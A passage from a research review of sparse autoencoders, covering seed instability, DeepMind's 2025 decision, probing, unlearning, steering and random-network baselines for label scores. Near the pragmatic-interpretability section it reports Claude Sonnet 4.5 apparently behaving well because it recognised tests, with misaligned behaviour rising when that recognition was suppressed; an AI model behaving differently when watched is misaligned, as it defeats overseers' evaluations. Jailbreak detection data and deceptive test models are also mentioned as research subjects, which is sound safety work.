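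The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is therefore stronger than the evidence that the latents in large ones are composite. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

Dorrell's theory suggests that widening a dictionary has no natural stopping point. As it widens, an optimal dictionary keeps refining its categories until, in the limit, each separate direction in the data has its own latent. His analysis covers the standard penalty and leaves out the constraints of particular encoders, and no real dictionary comes near that limit. Still, it suggests that adding latents does not necessarily bring a dictionary closer to the model's units.

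### Different seeds give different latents

SAE training starts from random parameter values set by a number called the seed. If an SAE simply uncovered a model's units, changing the seed shouldn't matter much.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They did this once by comparing encoders (what activates a latent) and once by comparing decoders (the direction it adds). They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds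 to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far closer than unrelated directions would be in so many dimensions but is not a perfect match.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When the comparison on Pythia was extended to nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

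Some of the unshared latents had very good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and its similarity to the first latent was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the country-name latent. The label's score would also have given someone who had trained only the first SAE no reason to suspect that the latent depended on the seed.

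A much larger study had less discouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other SAEs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

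The unstable latents mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones from the reconstruction, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable latents still made the predictions only slightly worse. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

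Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided that region differently. The curved concepts that Bhalla and colleagues described could explain this, because the seed may determine how an SAE divides a curve. In their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, some latents represented a year's decade and others represented a particular final digit.

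Stability across seeds doesn't prove that a latent is a unit of the model. Absorption lowers the loss, so independent runs could all contain the same error. Comparing runs with different seeds can expose arbitrary choices in a dictionary but may miss a bias that every run shares.

### The best evidence for fixed units

The most direct challenge to this criticism came in October 2026, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). Peng and colleagues assume that a model's representations are sparse mixtures of fixed directions, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs recover more of these atoms as they increase in size, beginning with the most common. If they are right, we should expect SAEs to vary when their dictionaries are too small to hold every atom.

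The theory makes falsifiable predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two large embedding models using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five of the larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, while the overlap for principal component analysis was mostly zero and never above 15%.

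The theory's most surprising prediction was that general latents should return once a dictionary is large enough to hold both the general feature and its special cases, whereas feature splitting suggests that they disappear as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and found that the two largest dictionary sizes recovered every level best. In some cases a general latent disappeared at an intermediate size and returned at a larger one.

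The apparent contradiction with Dorrell's result arises because the two theories assume different objectives. Dorrell's objective penalises all activity, so a general latent and a specific one together always incur a larger penalty than one composite. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and add no penalty within that limit. Only the composite works with a limit of one, but with a limit of two, the blue square's activation (1, 1) has two equally good descriptions, so the composite has no advantage. Their theory therefore needs a suitable limit. Simulations suggest some leeway, but nobody knows the right value for a real model.

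The theory also assumes that features appear in many different combinations and that the directions in a dictionary are well separated, which excludes dictionaries like the one in the blue square example. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion of their uniqueness theorem is so strong that someone could take it as a reason to doubt the theorem's starting assumption.

The experiments used embeddings of whole texts, which may behave differently from the activations inside a model that writes text token by token. Most of the disputed SAEs are trained on such activations. Also, 70% of about 4,000 latents is roughly 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The results are good evidence for a stable core of common features in these models, but much weaker evidence about the many rare features, which would account for most of the labels in a large automated project.

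Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) present a more general theory in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They show that the true features give a nearly perfect solution when features overlap little and rarely occur together. Training can still get stuck at a worse solution, in which one latent responds to several features while other latents stay dead. Tang and colleagues call this absorption, although it differs from the "short" case, where absorption lowers the loss. Hierarchies also fit poorly with their assumption that features rarely occur together, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

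### What newer designs repair

Several newer SAE designs target these faults. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activations on its own. The design is meant to reduce absorption. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", it needs the "starts with S" latent to be active on "short" to reconstruct the activations. This reduces the training pressure for the general latent to stay inactive on such words.

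*Enforcing Orderedness* uses a related idea, giving the latents a fixed order of importance to make SAEs more consistent between runs. HierarchicalTopK, another related method, trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared it with other designs on GPT-2, using 16,384 latents for each. In the table, "variance explained" is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

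| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The oldest design is the most stable but rebuilds the activations least accurately. HierarchicalTopK is much more stable for a small loss of accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs and used those that recurred most often to start a new SAE. It was more stable than the usual kind and almost as accurate. With longer training alone, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

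None of these changes deals with curved concepts. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs, including Matryoshka, on Llama 3.1 8B, and on average the SAEs spread a curved concept over many more latents than its shape required. Absorption and seed dependence, by contrast, seem to be at least partly dictionary errors that better training can reduce.

### Dictionaries as clusterings

One can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still think SAEs are worth using. On this view, a dictionary is one way of sorting a model's activations into categories, and several different dictionaries can be useful. Paulo and Belrose draw roughly this conclusion from their own negative result. They recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and describe the search for features as looking for useful ways to divide that space into categories.

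Some researchers already use SAEs like this. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into broad types, a method it calls subspace clustering. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the SAE's training objective from a topic model, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of themes. They conclude that latents are themes rather than directions for steering. That contrast is probably too sharp, since Andrylie and colleagues used latents to steer which language Llama writes in. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also fits this view, reporting preliminary evidence that the whole set of latents active at once is meaningful to study.

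A clustering method will find clusters in almost anything, so defenders of SAEs still need to show that the categories reflect what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although labels could still score well. The stable latents in the trained model therefore seem to depend on something it learned, whether or not they are its basic units.

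If dictionaries are clusterings, non-uniqueness rules out only the ambitious use of SAEs to list everything a model represents. The number of latents labelled "deception" would depend on the dictionary's size and seed, and finding none would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Non-uniqueness matters little to researchers who use latents only as leads, and a second dictionary with different categories might even help them by finding things the first one missed.

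Absorption is a problem even for this modest use, because a category for words starting with S that silently leaves out "short" is a poor detector, whatever the model's true units are. Linear probes don't have this gap, and they beat SAEs in the practical tests behind Google DeepMind's 2025 decision.

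## Google DeepMind's 2025 decision and the evidence behind it

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would stop prioritizing fundamental research on SAEs. Until then, the team had been one of the main developers of SAEs. In an earlier progress update, it had listed scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them as its two main goals.

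Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in an informal post. They had no list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, and weren't sure such a list could exist, so they looked for practical evidence. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems, such as working out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something possible that is difficult without them. The team therefore wanted a downstream task, one that can be described without mentioning interpretability, on which to compare SAEs with well-built alternatives. It would have been encouraged if SAEs had performed better, or nearly as well while working in a clearly different way.

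Unlike a label score, a test like this can show that latents are missing something people need, though it can't prove that they are the model's own units.

### Detecting harmful requests

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. A harmful request still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

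Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe uses the whole activation, so it can pick up patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. A detector that uses only a few SAE latents should be less prone to this, if the latents match relevant concepts such as danger or violence.

For training, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, and also added instructions that made a harmful text innocuous, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") data came from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous instructions. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The detectors read activations from layer 20 of the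 chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Detectors based on a single latent were much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Detectors that combined around 20 latents were nearly perfect on the training and validation data but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

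Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe's AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of the probe on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. So the SAE was losing information that mattered for the task, and the limit on the number of latents wasn't the only problem.

Smith and colleagues offered several possible explanations. The SAE's dictionary might have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Accidental patterns might have latents as clean as those for real signs of harm, in which case using only a few latents wouldn't help avoid them. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, and then even a perfect dictionary could fail. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true, but their experiment couldn't distinguish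 between them.

### A better detector with a lower label score

The original SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations. The researchers therefore retrained them on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. In some runs, they first reset a share of the latents to random values, in case the existing latents were all already in use and couldn't adapt to chat.

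The SAEs with reset latents still made better detectors than the originals, but their automated label scores could be lower. When they were, choosing between the two by label score would have meant picking the worse detector.

Smith and colleagues suggested that this happened because the retraining was short, which left the new latents less well trained than the ones they replaced. The old latents, on this account, had raised the average label score even if they were no use for detecting harm. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for any average label score, because a clear latent raises the average whether or not anyone needs it.

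The result comes from only one comparison, and the team called its conclusions uncertain. The reset itself made no significant difference to detection, and retraining without it improved detection without the same drop in the label score. The experiment shows that label scores and usefulness can diverge, but not how often.

### Finding faults in the data

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its own dataset. One of the latents that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a detector could have scored well just by treating questions as safe.

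The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe's success was partly due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this, and weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. They also thought they could probably have found it using simpler methods with more time.

This supports the modest case for SAEs as a source of leads, since the researchers could confirm the problem by reading the dataset.

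### Probing on 113 datasets

Smith and colleagues said their own experiment wasn't enough to justify a change of direction. They also cited three other studies, on probing, unlearning and steering. These weren't all independent of the team, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, its leader, worked on the probing study and Arthur Conmy worked on the unlearning study.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on test data. They then added detectors based on 16 or 128 SAE latents to the practitioner's options. If SAEs were useful, this addition should have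 improved the test results.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAEs to help much in these conditions. They then tried four harder ones: very few examples, far more examples of one class than the other, incorrect labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of them.

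In one case the reason was easy to find. A latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test examples into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Nothing in the label indicated this. Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so nobody searching the labels for Italy would have found it.

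Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs on a biology task, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAEs won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last token, up from 2.2% when the SAEs also used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a good way to combine information from different tokens.

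The two lead researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong baseline. When they looked for faults in datasets, for example, one latent drew their attention to ungrammatical sentences that a grammar benchmark had marked as correct, but an ordinary classifier also found them. They still thought SAEs were more convenient for finding such faults and might reveal patterns that a single classifier would miss.

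The study also compared eight SAE designs released in 2023 and 2024. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so better reconstruction had not clearly made SAEs more useful.

### Unlearning and steering

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They tested each model on multiple-choice questions that it had originally answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

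Setting a latent to zero, the obvious way to remove it, didn't work. One latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and was active on the correct answer to a question about bats and antibiotic resistance. The model was still more than 99% confident in that answer when the latent was set to zero. It switched to a wrong answer, with similar confidence, only when the researchers forced the latent to about −20. The latent's direction could disrupt the model's reasoning, but the model could apparently answer the question without the latent's normal activity.

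Farrell and colleagues compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which retrains some of the model's parameters. Forcing several latents to negative values could remove about as much knowledge. It did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to its predictions on ordinary text. They concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before SAEs could compete. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a version of the approach.

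The evidence on steering came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests both detection and steering. Detection means identifying text that contains a concept, and steering means making the model work the concept into its answers. The benchmark uses two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automated labels of Gemma Scope latents. To score steering, a language model separately rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

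The table gives average results for some of the methods. "Difference in means" uses the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
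| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows show that the SAEs' poor detection score came largely from the labels. When the researchers chose the latent using labelled examples instead of its automated label, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often had a latent that could detect the concept reasonably well, but the automated labels led to a different one being chosen. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automated labels, which they said tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

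However, choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. Linear probes were even worse at steering than SAEs, so the simplest tool for one task may work poorly for another.

### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the harmful-intent experiment didn't test what the team thought it did. In an exchange on X, Nanda had said that people originally hoped SAEs would find unexpected things, represent them crisply and ideally break activations down completely, and that the team had tested the second and third hopes. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE, with clear latents and nothing missing, might not produce detectors that generalise better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this claim wasn't really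 about SAEs and that the arguments for it had always been fairly weak.

Nanda answered that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Attempts to use SAEs for several practical tasks had failed, and researchers kept finding problems such as absorption and missing features. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He would have been happy with SAEs that did slightly worse than linear probes, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

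Marks's objection is good against the detectors built from a few latents, and Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should win. The objection is weaker against the probe trained on reconstructions, which could use everything the SAE had preserved and still did worse on unfamiliar data. That result is direct evidence that the SAE's description of the activations was incomplete.

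A commenter on the post raised a related problem: the test uses a human definition of harm, but the model's own concept may be slightly different. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then score lower wherever the two differ. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would more directly address the dispute over whether latents are the model's own units.

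Marks proposed a different test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a detector may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on three tasks, with language models in place of people. One model labelled the eight most relevant latents and another ranked them by relevance, so that the researchers could drop those that looked only accidentally related to the task. This raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, but on the third the detector needed all eight latents. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by moving to unfamiliar data.

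Marks and Nanda also drew different lessons from the success of linear probes. Marks argued that using a probe only as a classifier isn't interpretability, so when a probe performs best, interpretability as a whole looks less necessary. Conmy replied that he had indeed become less optimistic about the whole field.

Marks thought interpretability would be most valuable where people can't get the data they need to separate good reasoning from bad. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had removed a classifier's reliance on gender by switching off gender-related latents, without using labelled data about gender. A commenter doubted that people willing to put in the effort would often lack such data. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since worked well on the same task.

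### What the team decided

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". It planned to work on other problems, including how models change during training, what happens inside test models built to deceive, and how to interpret models that reason at length. It also said that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and doubted that SAEs or closely related methods would transform interpretability any time soon.

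Smith and colleagues said they would keep using SAEs, that others should still work on them, and that they might return to the research themselves if someone made progress on the main problems. They wanted future work to focus on the limitations of SAEs rather than on small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity. They didn't claim to know which limitations were permanent, and pointed to Matryoshka SAEs as a fairly small change that had reduced absorption.

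The decision supports premise 1, that the status of latents is in dispute, because one of the groups that had invested most in SAEs no longer expected them to reveal a model's true concepts. It was not a decision about automation. The team used automated labels in its own experiments and did not argue in the post that researchers should stop using language models to label latents.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the move to pragmatic interpretability

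Nine months later, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, its largest collection of SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they were responding to a surge of research using SAEs to study how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

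The release is consistent with the March decision. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that fundamental research on tools like SAEs remained a lower priority. The team was providing a tool that other people wanted, and it applied what it had learned from its earlier experiments. Every SAE trained on a base model now has a version adapted to the chat model, as the March post recommended.

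In December 2025 the team also announced a broader move to what it calls "pragmatic interpretability". It stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and chose problems it considered important for making advanced AI safe. Researchers would measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple methods before complicated ones. The team said it made the change mainly because more capable models had created new problems to study, and because interpretability's useful results so far had come from partial understanding, while complete understanding still seemed far away.

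The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs, but felt that this had taught it little about whether SAEs could make activations understandable. It now considered SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things, but thought that researchers who already know what they are looking for should usually build a dataset and study it directly.

One of its examples was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than ordinary steering in this case.

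### A 2026 reply on steering

The evidence on steering has since become more favourable to SAEs. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs because it relied on automated labels. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". If a latent was often active in posts with a certain tag and rarely in others, that tag became its label. They discarded tags with too few examples and kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags.

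On Gemma 2 9B, latents chosen in this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, at least for several of the forums, but prompting was still better. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs can outperform simple baselines. This seems true of difference in means but not of prompting, the simplest baseline. Steering could also have odd effects. When the researchers turned up a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking.

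Better labels may not account for the whole improvement. AxBench sampled concepts from a broad list of labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches for fairly common topics. Latents picked by their method also steered better than random ones when both kept their original automated labels, so choosing good latents mattered too. But in their test, 100 random latents with automated labels produced results close to those in AxBench, which suggests that differences in the test itself didn't cause the improvement.

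AxBench is therefore weaker evidence against dictionaries than it first appeared, and stronger evidence against automated labels. The new method loses some of the appeal of SAEs because it needs labelled data, which could also be used to train a probe or fine-tune the model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as a kind of controlled damage, more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product. They also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach.

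## What automated label scores can and cannot detect

Label scores can detect some of the ways a dictionary can be wrong. Premise 2 of the argument against scaling up, that the scores would look good even if the dictionary were wrong, therefore doesn't hold for every kind of error.

### What a label score depends on

The pipeline scores a label by comparing a language model's predictions from the label with the latent's recorded activity on the same text. The score therefore depends on the label and on zᵢ (the strength of latent i on each token), but not on dᵢ (the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction) or on what happens in later layers of the model being interpreted.

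A latent's effect on the model's output depends on all of these. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) approximates the effect with the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how small changes in the activations alter the output. Removing latent i changes the output by roughly

−zᵢ J dᵢ

If J dᵢ is zero, the latent can be active on exactly the text its label describes without affecting the output, and its label would get the same score as if the latent were essential. The paper also proves that the similarity of two latents' directions can vary independently of the similarity of their activity, even when the SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. Two latents could therefore be active on the same text, and deserve the same label, but add quite different directions.

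Researchers can test a latent's effects separately. *SAEExplainer* (2026) computes an "output score" by amplifying a latent while the model writes, doing the same with two random latents, and asking a language model to identify which text matches the first latent's label. This is closer to what the critics want, but it shows what a latent does when amplified, which may differ from what it normally does. For example, Farrell and colleagues' latent for evolution changed Gemma's answer only when they set it to a large negative value.

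Low scores are hard to interpret too. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose point out that scores based on labels mix up the quality of the label with the interpretability of the latent. A latent with a clear pattern can score badly because the labelling model missed it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the best-known null baseline, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. For some copies, they redrew every parameter at random but preserved the mean and variance of each weight matrix. For others, they kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomised everything else. They also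 used the models as they were before training. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

The scores for trained and randomised models largely overlapped. They differed more in small models, which fits an earlier finding that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different representation each time. Scores fell to about chance, so the pipeline doesn't produce good scores from pure noise.

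Their examples suggest that the SAEs trained on random networks learned latents for individual words. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or a vehicle's documents. In a randomised copy, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. It is often easy to describe such a latent and predict where it will be active.

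A short calculation shows how this structure can survive. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features have new directions, but their strengths are unchanged and therefore just as sparse. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They didn't establish which effect explains their main result.

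Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may be interpreting the random networks correctly, since passing on the identity of a word is a simple computation. If so, we can't conclude from a good label score that a latent reflects anything the model has learned.

A different measure did separate the models. For each latent, the researchers calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

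H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models and was generally lower in the randomised ones. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that combined high entropy with good label scores. These were active on many different words but still had a pattern that a label could capture.

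Entropy is a rough measure of how abstract a latent is, and the study covered one family of models. The result may also depend on the kind of data. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are often already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be.

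The problem also occurs outside language models. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) compares a network trained on particle-physics data with two controls. One is an untrained copy of the network. The other shuffles each of the activation's 128 entries separately, which preserves each neuron's values but destroys their combinations. Standard measures of SAE quality failed to separate the trained network from either control.

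### Good reconstruction with most features missing

Null baselines can't show how many real features a dictionary has missed. In the first of two experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each with a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and about 20 active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and target for how many should be active.

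When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about one example in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

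An SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features, because with frequencies distributed this way, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity. The latents it learns for common features could all have excellent labels, and the average label score would not reflect the missing features because it covers only the latents that exist.

The artificial features were independent of one another, but we would expect a language model's features to be correlated. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with more realistic correlations, and TopK again came closest to the true features. This advantage may not matter in practice, because on real activations random baselines found it no harder to rival TopK than the other designs.

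### Random directions with good labels

In the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but restricted how parts of them could learn. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions dᵢ at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder learn but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

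In the paper's main comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on labels and fully trained SAEs score 0.90. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test changes one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about it stay the same.

The headline label and editing scores come from the soft-frozen SAE baseline, while the headline probing score comes from the baseline with a completely fixed decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

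| What the researchers restricted | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

There is a good objection to calling the soft-frozen directions random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point u can be written as

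d = 0.8u + 0.6v

where v is any direction perpendicular to u. The second part has length 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training is free to choose v. If a real feature is perpendicular to u, the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature will almost certainly have a cosine similarity below 0.8 with every starting direction. But a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still carry a lot of information about the feature.

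Tightening the limit partly answers the objection. At a similarity of 0.95, where the free part has length 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. But 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical similarity between random directions, and the researchers don't report label scores for the tighter limits.

The fully frozen setup is a cleaner test, and its results are weaker. Fixing the decoder cut the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55. Probing scores fell less, but the encoder could still learn when each latent should be active. The random directions also came from a distribution fitted to the spread of Gemma's real activations. With directions chosen uniformly at random, the probing score was 0.67. Picking the best of 73,728 latents for a probe will also turn up some that match a concept by chance.

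On Llama 3 8B, the editing scores were much closer, at 0.53 for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE and 0.49 for several frozen ones. One of the frozen SAEs scored 0.49 even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing. The test averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. The close scores on Llama therefore provide little information about SAEs.

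The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in every comparison, and were significantly better at probing and editing in about two-thirds of cases. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" them. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

For premise 2, the label scores matter most. They don't depend on the decoder, so it isn't surprising that an SAE with restricted directions and a trained encoder can have good labels. Holding the encoder fixed is the harder test, and it did make the labels worse. Only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, whereas the average score for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. Label scores can therefore detect a dictionary whose latents are active in mostly arbitrary patterns, but they are much less able to detect one whose directions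 are wrong.

### What an average hides

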